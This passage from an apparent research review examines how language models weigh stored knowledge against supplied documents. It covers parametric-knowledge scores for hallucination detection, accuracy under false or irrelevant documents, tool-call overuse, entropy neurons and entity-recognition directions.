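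*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025), a variant of the detector, comes closer to measuring this relation by replacing PKS with the change in estimated semantic entropy across a feed-forward layer. Semantic entropy is the spread of meanings among a model's sampled answers, and a trained probe estimates it from the vectors before and after the layer. Wang uses the absolute value of the change, so the score doesn't show whether a layer made the model more or less certain. Keeping the sign would give a fairly direct test of whether feed-forward layers usually raise confidence. Wang reports accuracy 3% to 10% better than ReDeEP's.

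### The opposite result for citations

Dassen and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B write long reports from up to 15 documents. Each sentence cites one source by number, and a citation is wrong if that source doesn't support the sentence. The documents are machine-translated into English and come from NeuCLIR 2024, a shared test for search systems.

A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged whether each cited document supported the claim. Two people checked 100 of these judgments. Corrected for chance, their agreement with the model was 0.68, where 1 is perfect, close to their agreement with each other of 0.71. The final data contain 208 correct and 93 wrong citations from the 3B model, and 465 correct and 107 wrong ones from the 8B model. These samples are small for comparing scores from hundreds of components, and citations from the same report are unlikely to be independent.

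In both models, the Parametric Force Score (PFS), the length of a feed-forward layer's output, was higher at correct citations. Attention to the first token of the prompt was also higher, and Dassen and colleagues think this attention helps the model combine information. They conclude that stored knowledge can corroborate a source. For example, a document may give the usual dose of a drug as 100 mg, matching the figure stored in the model.

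They did not change the feed-forward layers to see whether citations got better or worse, so the evidence for corroboration is a correlation. Their own example also shows the limits of that correlation. In one version of a report, the model cites a document that gives the dose as 100 mg, and in another it makes the same claim but cites one that gives it as 10 mg. They describe PFS as high in the second case too, and attribute the error to weak use of the cited document.

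It is also unclear what "higher PFS" means here. The procedure ranks layers by how strongly their scores correlate with the label, then selects the most predictive summary of the scores, which could be a trend across layers. If that summary were the slope, a high value would mean that the vectors get longer from layer to layer, and their average length could still be the same for right and wrong citations. Reporting PFS for each layer, as Sun and colleagues do for PKS, would make the finding easier to interpret.

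The ranking of the confidence measures also reverses. Perplexity detected wrong citations with an AUC of 0.638 for the 3B model and 0.670 for the 8B model, while P(True) scored 0.481 for both. For the 8B model, perplexity beat all three classifiers trained on ECS and PKS, which scored between 0.536 and 0.613. The complete FACTUM detector scored higher than perplexity, up to 0.737.

Perplexity may do well because the probability of the citation digit measures the model's confidence in which source to cite. P(True) may do badly because a claim can be true even when its citation is wrong. Correct citations tended to have both higher PFS and higher token probabilities, as the hypothesis predicts. But Dassen and colleagues report no correlation between the two, and each could be related to correctness for a different reason.

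### Why the results might differ

PKS and PFS measure different things, so they could move in opposite directions on the same answers. Dassen and colleagues computed PKS at the citations for their comparison with ReDeEP, but they report only how well the classifiers did. They don't report the sign of the PKS difference, which would show whether the choice of score explains the disagreement.

Evidence from a third score suggests that Sun and colleagues' result does not depend on the logit lens. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of a feed-forward layer's value vectors that receive a positive weight. In Llama 3 8B, this share was higher for "unfaithful" answers than for "faithful" ones in layers 20 to 29. The share does not reflect the size of each weight, so a layer with a few very large weights could have a low share and a high PFS.

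The labels are also unusual because they describe answers given without the document. Huang and colleagues asked each question five times and kept the most common answer if it appeared at least three times. They called it unfaithful if GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus both judged that it conflicted with the document. Because the documents are accurate, the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" mostly mark whether an answer from memory was right or wrong.

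Their comparison may therefore reflect errors from memory more than failures to use the document. If so, the feed-forward layers were more active when the remembered answer was wrong. If the right answers were also more consistent, as they usually are, then more activity went with less confidence, contrary to the hypothesis. Huang and colleagues know how many of the five attempts gave each answer, so they could check this, but they don't report activity by level of agreement.

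The choice of tokens to score probably matters more than the choice of score. Sun and colleagues look for unsupported facts and average over a whole answer, including the facts it states. Dassen and colleagues look for wrong citation digits and score only the digit. In the dosage example, the claim is the same in both reports and only the digit differs.

Scoring the words of the claim before each citation would show how much this matters. If PFS is higher on those words when no document supports the claim, but lower at the digit when the citation is wrong, the two findings are compatible. Comparing right and wrong citations with the same digit would also help. If the model cites document 1 correctly more often than document 12, the PFS difference could partly reflect which numbers it writes.

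The models' age is a less likely explanation. Sun and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, using answers labeled by three annotators. PKS alone, with its weight required to be positive, detected unsupported answers on RAGTruth with an AUC of 0.610. Detection was weaker than in Llama 2 7B, but higher PKS was still associated with unsupported answers.

An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Dassen and colleagues used, also links unsupported answers with stored knowledge. In *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) look for two perpendicular directions in the residual stream, one for stored knowledge and one for the document. They learn the directions by comparing the model's internal vectors under instructions to use only prior knowledge, only the document, or both.

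At each token, each direction's share is the vector's length along that direction divided by the sum of its lengths along both. If the lengths are 3 and 2, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. On RAGTruth, the average share of stored knowledge was 0.54 for unsupported answers and 0.51 for supported ones. This difference has the same sign as the one for PKS, but it is small, and the share is slightly above half even for supported answers.

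This share might reflect how strongly the model tends to follow memory rather than how much knowledge it recalls, because the researchers learned the directions from instructions about which source to use. It is also unclear which model's answers were labelled. Kuleshova and colleagues say that, among the models they tested, RAGTruth has annotations only for Mistral 7B and the Llama 2 models. If Islam and colleagues used labels for another model's answers, their scores describe how Llama 3.1 8B processes that text, not why the other model went wrong.

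A more promising explanation is that using stored knowledge helps when it agrees with the document and hurts when it doesn't. Islam and colleagues found that the model's vectors leaned toward stored knowledge when it gave the same answer as the document, and toward the document when the two conflicted. A model can therefore rely heavily on stored knowledge and still give an answer that the document fully supports. This evidence comes partly from comparing data sets, because most conflicts are in two sets of questions with false documents, while agreement is more common in the two that test common sense and general reasoning.

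The conflict result also makes it harder to explain unsupported answers as cases where stored knowledge overrides the document. In the data sets with many conflicts, answers usually followed the document. Unsupported answers may come from the less common cases where the model did not follow it, and an average over all conflicts would hide those cases.

The best test would use the same questions with documents that agree with a model's memory and documents that contradict it. For each fact the model can recall, researchers could supply one document of each kind, separate the answers that follow the document from those that don't, and compute both PKS and PFS at the tokens that state the fact. If agreement between document and memory explains the dispute, high scores should predict unsupported answers only when the document contradicts memory.

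### Turning stored knowledge down

If strong recall causes unsupported answers, weakening it should make them less probable. Huang and colleagues set the output of eight feed-forward layers to zero, choosing the layers where unfaithful answers had shown the most extra activity. The unfaithful answers became less probable. But removing eight layers could make any answer less probable, so the effect on faithful answers matters just as much, and the appendix is inconsistent about it. Huang and colleagues report in one paragraph that faithful answers became more probable, and in a later one that they became slightly less probable.

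The results are mixed for questions where memory conflicts with the document. With the document in the prompt, removing the layers raised the perplexity of the right answer from 7.35 to 46.89, equivalent to a fall in average token probability from about 0.14 to 0.02. The responses' similarity to the answer from memory fell from 0.63 to 0.49, and their similarity to the answer in the document fell from 0.81 to 0.63. By these measures, the change weakened recall but also made the model worse at using the document.

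However, with the layers removed, responses matched the document's answer more often (68.6%, up from 63.4%) and the remembered answer less often (6.3%, down from 10.9%). Huang and colleagues don't explain why matches with the document improved while similarity and perplexity got worse. Output that is shorter or closer to the expected format could match more often without the model being any surer of the answer.

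The full method removes the layers and then trains the model to rely on documents. The table compares its results with those of versions that each change one part, averaged over the six data sets.

| Version, all with extra training | Matches the document | Matches memory |
|---|---|---|
| Selected feed-forward layers removed | 69.5% | 6.2% |
| Nothing removed | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Random feed-forward layers removed | 67.7% | 7.2% |
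| Attention removed in the selected layers | 68.4% | 6.8% |

The training accounts for nearly all of the improvement in following the document. Removing the selected layers lowers the share of answers that still come from memory by less than one percentage point. That fits with these layers contributing to recall, but it gives little reason to think they are the main cause of unsupported answers.

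In the same study, the more consistently the model answered a question from memory, the more often it kept its remembered answer despite the document. When the most common remembered answer had appeared only once in five attempts, the model repeated it 3% of the time with the document in the prompt. Consistency is a measure of confidence, so this supports some link between confidence and the use of stored knowledge. But an answer that appears once in five attempts is unlikely to come up again anyway, so part of the increase would occur even if the document had the same influence on every question.

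Islam and colleagues made a gentler change to Llama 3.1 8B. They set the stored-knowledge component of each vector to about its average in supported answers, then generated the answers again. Without any change, a larger Llama model judged 243 of 450 answers on RAGTruth to be unsupported. This fell to 202 when they reduced the stored-knowledge component, 221 when they strengthened the document component, and 193 when they did both.

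The reported p-values are below 0.0001 for the first of these reductions and 0.048 for the second. Recalculating from the counts alone gives about 0.008 and 0.16, so the effect of strengthening the document component could be due to chance. A test that pairs the old and new answers to each question might give stronger results. The first reduction, from 243 to 202, is still better causal evidence than the tenfold increase, because the change that produced it keeps the component within its normal range. But 202 of the 450 answers remained unsupported, so excess use of stored knowledge, as measured here, explains only some of the errors.

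Sun and colleagues combine both kinds of change in a correction that acts only when the detector's score for a token is high. For Llama 2 on RAGTruth, it multiplies the output of the copying heads by 5 and the output of the selected feed-forward layers by 0.2. Islam and colleagues report that the corrected model won 172 comparisons with the unchanged model, tied 179 and lost 99. Because the correction changes attention and feed-forward layers together, we can't tell from these results how much of the effect came from reducing the use of stored knowledge.

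### When the model loses track of the document

Unsupported answers may result less from strong memory than from losing what the document said. Sun and colleagues examined unsupported answers from Llama 2 7B, and GPT-4o judged the passage with the most attention to be relevant to the error in 77.5% of cases. The model had usually attended to the right text, but its answer did not reflect what the text said.

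In tests with false passages, Kuleshova and colleagues compared three answers: the one in the passage, the one from memory, and an unrelated name of the same general kind. Shuffling the directions that barely show up in the logit lens made the passage's answer less probable, while the remembered answer and the unrelated name became more probable by almost the same amount. If the model had switched to memory, the remembered answer should have gained much more. This hints that the model fell back on whatever sounded plausible.

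They turn this into a detector called DarkLens, which keeps PKS but replaces ECS with the share of a vector's length that lies in those directions. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, its AUC was 5 to 8 points higher than ReDeEP's for all three models tested. On short news summaries, it had the highest AUC for five of six models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B. Since DarkLens still relies on PKS, much of the improvement probably comes from better measuring how the model uses the document. DarkLens also gives PKS a positive weight, so it treats high PKS as a sign of unsupported output in these newer models too.

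High PKS could then result from the model losing the document's content. If attention hasn't brought the answer into the residual stream, more of the prediction is left for the later feed-forward layers to determine, whether they recall a fact or produce a guess.

Researchers could separate these cases by checking whether the unsupported content matches the model's answer without the document. If memory overrides the document, PKS should be higher when the two match. If PKS is just as high when they differ, it reflects the model having to fill a gap, which may have little to do with how much the model knows or how confident it is.

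## Confidence when a document is supplied or could be fetched

A document in the prompt can make a model confident with little help from stored knowledge. Suppose a model answering from memory gives "Apple" a probability of 0.3 as the owner of Beats Music. If the prompt includes a passage that names Apple as the owner, attention can copy the name to the position where the answer begins, and the probability might rise to 0.95. Because "Apple" is already far ahead, the later feed-forward layers have little left to change, so PKS is low. If the passage named Sony instead, the model could give "Sony" a probability of 0.95, also with a low PKS, and be wrong.

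Mixing questions with and without documents can therefore hide or reverse a correlation that holds within each group. Suppose three answers from memory have PKS values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and confidences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Three other answers, copied from documents, have PKS values of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 and confidences of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97. PKS and confidence are perfectly correlated within each set, but their correlation across all six answers is −0.45.

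### Correct, incorrect and irrelevant texts

In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave models three kinds of text along with TriviaQA questions. The correct text was a supporting document from the data set, which GPT-4o summarized if it was longer than 500 tokens. For the incorrect text, GPT-4o replaced every mention of the right answer with a plausible wrong one and left the rest unchanged. The irrelevant text was the correct text for an unrelated question. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

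| Model | No text | Correct | Incorrect | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.708 | 0.888 | 0.358 | 0.579 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.591 | 0.833 | 0.340 | 0.516 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.611 | 0.845 | 0.314 | 0.465 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.749 | 0.906 | 0.406 | 0.727 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.558 | 0.856 | 0.332 | 0.488 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.435 | 0.815 | 0.301 | 0.293 |

Llama 3 8B answered 70.8% of the questions correctly from memory but only 35.8% when given the incorrect text. It therefore stopped giving the right answer on at least 35% of the questions, about half of those it had answered correctly from memory. Even the irrelevant text, which doesn't mention the right answer, lowered its accuracy by 13 percentage points.

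Liu and colleagues then asked whether any measure of confidence could tell a helpful text from a harmful one. Their reference measure is the gain in log-likelihood:

gain = log p(right answer | question, text) − log p(right answer | question)

If the right answer has a probability of 0.2 without a text and 0.8 with the correct text, the gain is 1.39, using natural logarithms. If the incorrect text lowers the probability to 0.01, the gain is −3.00. Subtracting one gain from the other cancels the term for the probability without a text, so the comparison shows only which text makes the right answer more probable. Stated confidence was compared in the same way.

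They also built a score from PKS and ECS, the cosine similarity between an output token's vector, x, and the average vector, e, of the text that an attention head attends to most:

ECS = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

If e is (3, 4) and x is (4, 3), ECS is 24/25, or 0.96. Liu and colleagues average ECS over heads, layers and output tokens, average PKS over layers and output tokens, and combine them:

combined score = ECS − λ × PKS

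The factor λ brings PKS to the same scale as ECS. If ECS averages 0.40 and PKS averages 0.02, λ is 20. An answer with an ECS of 0.45 and a PKS of 0.018 then gets a score of 0.45 − 20 × 0.018 = 0.09.

Because of the minus sign, a high PKS lowers the score, which is meant to be a proxy for the gain in log-likelihood. Liu and colleagues also expect a high PKS to go with high confidence when there is no text. The two assumptions are compatible, since a text gives the model another way to find the answer, but the experiment doesn't test either one separately. Liu and colleagues report results only for the combined score, so PKS may contribute a lot or almost nothing.

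The next table shows how often each measure was higher for the correct text, averaged over the two Qwen models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. The comparison leaves out Llama 2 13B because of the computation required, and Gemma because its attention layers don't suit ECS.

| Measure | Correct text above incorrect | Correct text above irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Combined internal score | 79.2% | 84.3% |
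| Log-likelihood of the right answer | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Stated confidence, after answering | 19.9% | 65.9% |
| Stated confidence, before answering | 21.4% | 78.6% |

Ties can make stated confidence appear far worse than guessing at telling correct from incorrect texts. A success requires a higher rating for the correct text, so equal ratings count as failures, and these are probably common with whole-number ratings. A model can therefore score 20% without favouring incorrect texts. This happens if it gives equal ratings on 60% of the questions and the rest split evenly, or if it gives equal ratings on 80% and rates the correct text higher on all the others.

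Counting each tie as half a success would raise the 19.9% to at most 60%, even if every failure were a tie. In that case, the internal score would still be ahead, but by about 19 points instead of 59.

A tie may also be reasonable, because a model that has not stored a fact has no basis for being more confident when the text gives the right answer than when it gives a wrong one. The models did tend to report more confidence with the correct text than with the irrelevant one, especially before answering. Their confidence seems to track whether a text contains an answer much more reliably than whether that answer is true.

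Calculating the 84.8% for log-likelihood requires the right answer, so nobody could use this method to check a text when the answer is unknown. The log-likelihood of the right answer also doesn't measure the model's confidence in its own answer. A model that has read the false passage about Beats Music might give "Sony" a probability of 0.95 and "Apple" 0.01. The log-likelihood of "Apple" then falls because the model is confident in "Sony".

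The internal score is computed without the right answer, which makes its 79.2% more interesting. Some of its success probably comes from questions where the model ignored the false text and answered from memory, since such an answer would resemble the text less. But this can't explain all of the score's success for Llama 3 8B, which answered 35.8% of the questions correctly despite the false text. If the score had succeeded on all of these and been right half the time on the rest, its success rate would have been 68%, but it was 85.5%.

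The score may reflect a conflict between the text and the model's memory, even where the model gave the text's answer. It may also reflect the editing, for instance if the substituted name fits badly with the rest of the passage. Questions the model can't answer from memory would help decide between these explanations. For those questions, there is no remembered answer for the text to contradict, so a high success rate would point to the editing.

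### Answers from documents have higher probabilities

Liu and colleagues don't report how confident the models were in the answers they gave, but Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) provide some evidence on this in *ClashEval*. They asked models roughly 1,300 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and place names, with and without a document. In most of the documents, they had changed the right answer to a wrong one, ranging from slightly off to absurd. For GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, they also recorded the answers' token probabilities.

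Probabilities were spread fairly evenly for answers from memory, but the distribution for answers given with a document was "extremely right-tailed". Judging by the results below, this must mean that most of them were close to 1. To resolve conflicts between the document and the model's memory, Wu and colleagues generated one answer with the document and one without it, then kept the more probable one. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3% on cases where either source was right. Comparing percentiles instead of raw probabilities led the method to choose the remembered answer more often and raised accuracy to 75.4%.

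Percentiles help because high probabilities are common when the model can copy from a document. A remembered answer with a probability of 0.80 might rank above 70% of the model's other remembered answers, while an answer copied from a document might have a probability of 0.97 but rank above only 40% of its other answers from documents. Comparing percentiles would then favour the remembered answer, despite its lower probability. Most of the documents were wrong, so the high probabilities can't have come only from accurate documents.

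### When a document contradicts memory

A model's confidence in its remembered answer also affects whether it accepts a conflicting document. Wu and colleagues plotted how often the model followed the document against the probability of its remembered answer. The slope was negative on all six of their data sets, ranging from −0.1 to −0.45. If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the model follows the document 4 percentage points less often at the shallowest slope and 18 points less often at the steepest.

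Whether a model followed the document also depended on how plausible the document's answer was. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory (the right answer is 30 mg). It accepted 45 mg from an altered document but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Still, when its remembered answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time, compared with 31.3% for Claude Opus.

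Those models date from 2024. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested newer ones on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The study divided the questions into thirds by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page gets. In one condition, the prompt contained a single false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", followed by the question. In another, the conversation already included the model's answer from memory, and the user then said that a new source disagreed and gave the false sentence. The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer.

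| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, famous | After answering, obscure | After answering, famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

Every model except Llama accepted nearly all the false answers when given only the sentence, however famous the subject. Fame made a clear difference for four of the five models after they had given their own answer. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the strength of a memory matters mainly when the memory is actively competing with the document.

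However, his second condition both puts the model's answer into the conversation and warns the model of a disagreement. When GPT-5.5 was reminded of its earlier answer in a single prompt, without that warning, it accepted the false sentence 98.2% of the time. The resistance could therefore come from the warning, or from the answer appearing as the model's own turn in the conversation. He also used page views as a stand-in for confidence, which he did not measure. Models store more facts about famous subjects, so some of the effect may come from obscure questions where the model's first answer was a guess.

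Changing the instructions had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge. GPT-5.5 then gave the false answer 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%, compared with 100% for both when he told them to use only the document. These models evidently follow documents by default even when they could disregard them, so when they accept a false answer, it is only weak evidence that they had little confidence in their memory.

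*Task Matters* (2025) found that passages contradicting a model's stored knowledge lowered its accuracy even on tasks that call only for that knowledge, though less plausible passages lowered it less. According to Jeripity Venkata, GPT-5.2's accuracy on such tasks fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the passage was highly plausible.

A document that gives only part of the answer can make a model less confident. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, wrote questions that require one fact from a document and another that the model had already recalled correctly. For example, the document might say that an invented character was born on Earth, and the question would ask for the shape of the planet he was born on. On questions about invented biological entities, Llama 3.1 70B chose "unknown" 23.9% of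 the time with no document and 62.7% with one, although the questions could be answered only with the document. OpenAI's o1 chose "unknown" less often with the document, falling from 65.8% to 46.1%. When the instructions stressed that the document was insufficient and that the model should use its own knowledge, Llama's rate returned to 23.9%.

Studies of conflicts between a document and a model's stored knowledge need to measure the model's confidence before it sees the document. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) separates the probability of an answer given only the question from its probability given the question and the document. But in its experiment, the model gives its remembered answer with the document already in view, so the document may have influenced that answer. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the question without the document.

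The less reliable documents are, the less confident a model needs to be in its memory before it rejects one. Suppose a remembered answer has an 80% chance of being right and a document has a 90% chance, with independent errors. If they disagree, the document is right with probability 0.64 and memory with probability 0.29, and otherwise both are wrong. If only 60% of documents are right, the document's probability falls to 0.23 and memory's rises to 0.62. The model should therefore prefer the document in the first case and its memory in the second, even though its confidence in memory is the same. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) applies this idea with a method that learns a confidence for each fact the model states, sets the trust in the document as an explicit prior, and keeps both sources in the answer.

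### Deciding whether to fetch a document

If bad documents can lead a model to give up right answers, fetching one for every question isn't always a good policy. In Liu and colleagues' results, Llama 3 8B has an accuracy of 0.708 from memory, 0.888 with a correct text and 0.358 with an incorrect one. If every text a search returns is either correct or incorrect, at least 66% must be correct for fetching to improve on memory. If the bad texts are irrelevant instead of false, 42% is enough.

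A model that could identify which questions it can answer from memory would need to fetch documents only for the others. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, propose a score for this called Internal Confidence, which requires no training and no generated answer. They prompt the model to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer a question accurately, then use the logit lens to read the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at several layers and token positions. The score is a weighted average of these probabilities.

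The weights fall steeply with distance from the last layer and the last token. With the setting they used, the last layer gets 72% of the weight, the one before it 27%, and the rest about 1% combined. The token weights follow the same pattern, so about half of the total weight is on the last token's vector in the last layer.

On TriviaQA, Internal Confidence predicted whether the model would answer correctly with an AUC of 0.647 for Phi-3 mini (3.8 billion weights), 0.687 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.719 for Qwen 2.5 14B. Using only the last layer and last token gave 0.649, 0.554 and 0.678, so averaging over layers and tokens helped the two larger models but not Phi. Because the calibration error was about 25 points for Llama and 27 for Qwen, anyone using the score would need some questions with known answers to choose a cutoff.

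In a test with Phi on TriviaQA, the model answered from memory if its Internal Confidence score was above a cutoff and otherwise received search results. Chen, de Melo and colleagues report that some cutoffs reduced the number of searches without lowering accuracy. Internal Confidence was also faster than measures that require a generated answer, taking 0.3 seconds per question with Qwen on grade-school maths problems, compared with 10 to 181 seconds. The best of the slower measures, the probability of the whole answer, had an AUC of 0.685, slightly higher than Internal Confidence's 0.668.

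Models that decide when to get help don't seem to base the decision on what they can already do. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models maths problems and access to a Python interpreter. Each model first tried every problem eight times without the interpreter, and a problem counted as simple for that model if it was right at least half the time. On the simple problems from a grade-school test, the models called the interpreter an average of 0.93 times per problem. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 calls, DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.98, and ReTool-32B, a model trained to use tools, averaged 3.09.

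The calls often made answers worse, and accuracy on simple problems fell by an average of 3.3 to 14.5 points, depending on the type of model. A small part of this drop may come from how Zeng and colleagues chose the problems. A model that got five of eight attempts right partly by luck would tend to do slightly worse on the next eight, with or without a tool. This effect is too small to explain the largest losses, such as Llama 3.2 3B's fall from 88.6% to 39.4%.

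Another experiment tested whether tool use follows ability more closely. Models answered each problem 1,024 times without the tool, and the problems were grouped by the share of right answers. As that share rose, the answers agreed with each other more, as expected of a measure of confidence, but the number of tool calls did not consistently fall. Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.2 calls on problems it got right more than 90% of the time without the tool, although it averaged only 0.56 calls per simple problem in the first experiment. On problems it almost never got right, it often made no call.

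Zeng and colleagues attribute this partly to models underestimating what they know. After they trained ReTool-32B to prefer correct solutions with few calls, its calls fell by 82.8% and its accuracy rose by 3%. But a model might call a tool even when it is very confident, because training gives it no reason not to. By their own analysis, a call is worthwhile if

P(right with tool) − P(right without tool) > (weight on cost × extra cost) / reward for a right answer

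If training rewards only right answers, a call to fetch a document is worthwhile even if it raises the chance of a right answer by just 0.01 percentage points. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and a penalty of 0.05 per call, a single call has to raise that chance by more than 5 percentage points to be worthwhile.

Their training experiments support this explanation. When rewarded only for correct answers, Qwen 2.5 7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 tool calls per problem during training. With the penalty added, the trained model averaged 1.7 calls in the final tests instead of 5.1, and its accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. A tool call is therefore a poor sign of low confidence unless the model's training penalized calls.

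These experiments used only maths problems and a Python interpreter, so the models relied more on skill in calculation than on stored facts. A search engine, unlike an interpreter, can also return a false answer. A model that searches for a fact it already knows wastes a call, and may also replace a right answer with a wrong one it is confident in.

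## How confidence is formed and reported

A model can use the same amount of stored knowledge for two answers but be more confident in one. Some parts of the network change the output probabilities without adding facts. Stated confidence also depends on the model's training and the wording of the prompt.

### Neurons that adjust the output probabilities

Each neuron in a feed-forward layer consists of a key and a value vector, which the layer multiplies by the neuron's activation. In the last layer of several models, a few neurons have unusually long value vectors but hardly affect any word's score directly, because the vectors point in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. Training usually penalizes large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work.

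The final normalization step divides the residual stream by roughly its own length before the output matrix turns it into scores. Entropy neurons make the residual stream longer, so the division leaves everything else in it smaller, including the parts that determine the scores.

Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and the output matrix ignores the third entry. An entropy neuron adds 12 to that entry, which increases the length to 13. The first two entries stay the same, but normalization now divides them by 13 instead of 5, so every score shrinks by a factor of 2.6. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 for three candidate words become 1.54, 0.77 and 0.38. The leading word's probability falls from 0.84 to 0.56, but the words stay in the same order.

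This can distort the scores of knowledge use. If no other neuron in the layer were active, the layer would have a PKS of about 0.05 nats and a PFS of 12, even though the active neuron lowered confidence and supplied no fact. The correlation between last-layer PKS and confidence could therefore be negative for reasons unrelated to recall. Researchers could check for this by fixing the entropy neurons at their average activation and recomputing PKS.

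Stolfo and colleagues tested the explanation in GPT-2 Small by fixing individual neurons at their average activation. They measured the effect on the model's predictions with normalization working as usual, and again with its divisor held constant. Holding the divisor constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

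The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small seems to work as a hedge. It makes right predictions slightly less probable, but it also lowers the model's confidence when it would otherwise be very confident in a wrong word. Its effect is clearest when the same 100 tokens appear twice in a row, which makes the second copy easy to predict. Capping the neuron at its average activation from the first copy reduced entropy in the second by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Capping two of the other entropy neurons raised entropy slightly, which suggests that not all of them lower confidence.

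Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which change each word's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend toward these frequencies, and the neurons move a prediction closer to them or further away. Because the neurons change some words' scores more than others, they could also change which word scores highest.

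Two later studies connect entropy neurons with the use of documents. *INTRYGUE* (2026) tested them on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages. Fixing the 30 strongest entropy neurons at their average values consistently lowered the entropy of the answers, while doing the same to 50 random neurons in the same layer had almost no effect. The study also found that induction heads help activate entropy neurons. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, which is one way to copy from a prompt. Copying may therefore activate neurons that partly limit the model's confidence, and without this effect the high probabilities of answers taken from documents might be even higher.

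In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) report that when a prompt conflicts with a model's stored knowledge, entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt in a range of models, and that disabling these neurons significantly changes what the models generate. If a model always picks the most probable word, rescaling all the scores can't change its output, because the order of the words stays the same. So either the models chose words with some randomness, or the neurons also affect particular words.

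### How further training changes confidence

Instruction tuning often makes a model more confident. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training. The entropy neurons were largely the same in both, so Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons do not explain the difference in confidence. However, the same neurons could be more or less active after training, which the overlap would not show.

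Du and colleagues also looked at where the models store facts. They ran a model on a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France". They then copied internal vectors from the first run into the second, one layer and position at a time, and recorded how far each copy shifted the model's answer from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". The results form a map of which layers and positions matter for the fact. On seven data sets, the maps for Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning correlated at 0.98 or higher.

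Those correlations may be somewhat inflated, because the maps set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, and zeros in the same places make two maps agree more. Still, there is no sign that instruction tuning changed where the facts are stored. The maps don't measure how much either version uses its stored knowledge for a given answer, so we don't know whether confidence rose without any change in knowledge use.

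Reinforcement learning can also make a model overconfident. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined training in which a program checks the model's answers and correct ones are rewarded. Models became overconfident as their output probabilities concentrated on fewer options, and the gap in probability between right and wrong responses narrowed. Adding a training term that rewards more varied output reduced the overconfidence, and reversing the term's sign increased it.

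The researchers controlled the term directly, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of finished models. The term depends only on how spread out the probabilities are, not on any fact. Changing it could indirectly affect recall, but the simplest reading is that training can make a model more or less confident without teaching it anything about the answers.

### Recognizing a name

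Confidence can also depend on whether the model recognizes the subject of a question, which might help explain why models give higher ratings for famous subjects. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of recognition inside Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The text that activates a direction often suggests what it represents.

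They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They left out the rest. They then searched for directions that were active at the last token of the name for one group but rarely for the other. One direction responds to LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to the made-up player Wilson Brown and "Turquoise Submarine". Both directions respond this way across all four kinds of subject.

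To find out whether the directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the residual stream:

new vector = old vector + α × direction

The number α sets the strength of the change. For each kind of subject, the researchers asked the instruction-tuned version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown subjects. With the "unknown" direction added, the model declined to answer nearly every time. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write in this direction, it declined much less often. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The change added no facts about him, so a signal of familiarity was enough to make the model answer.

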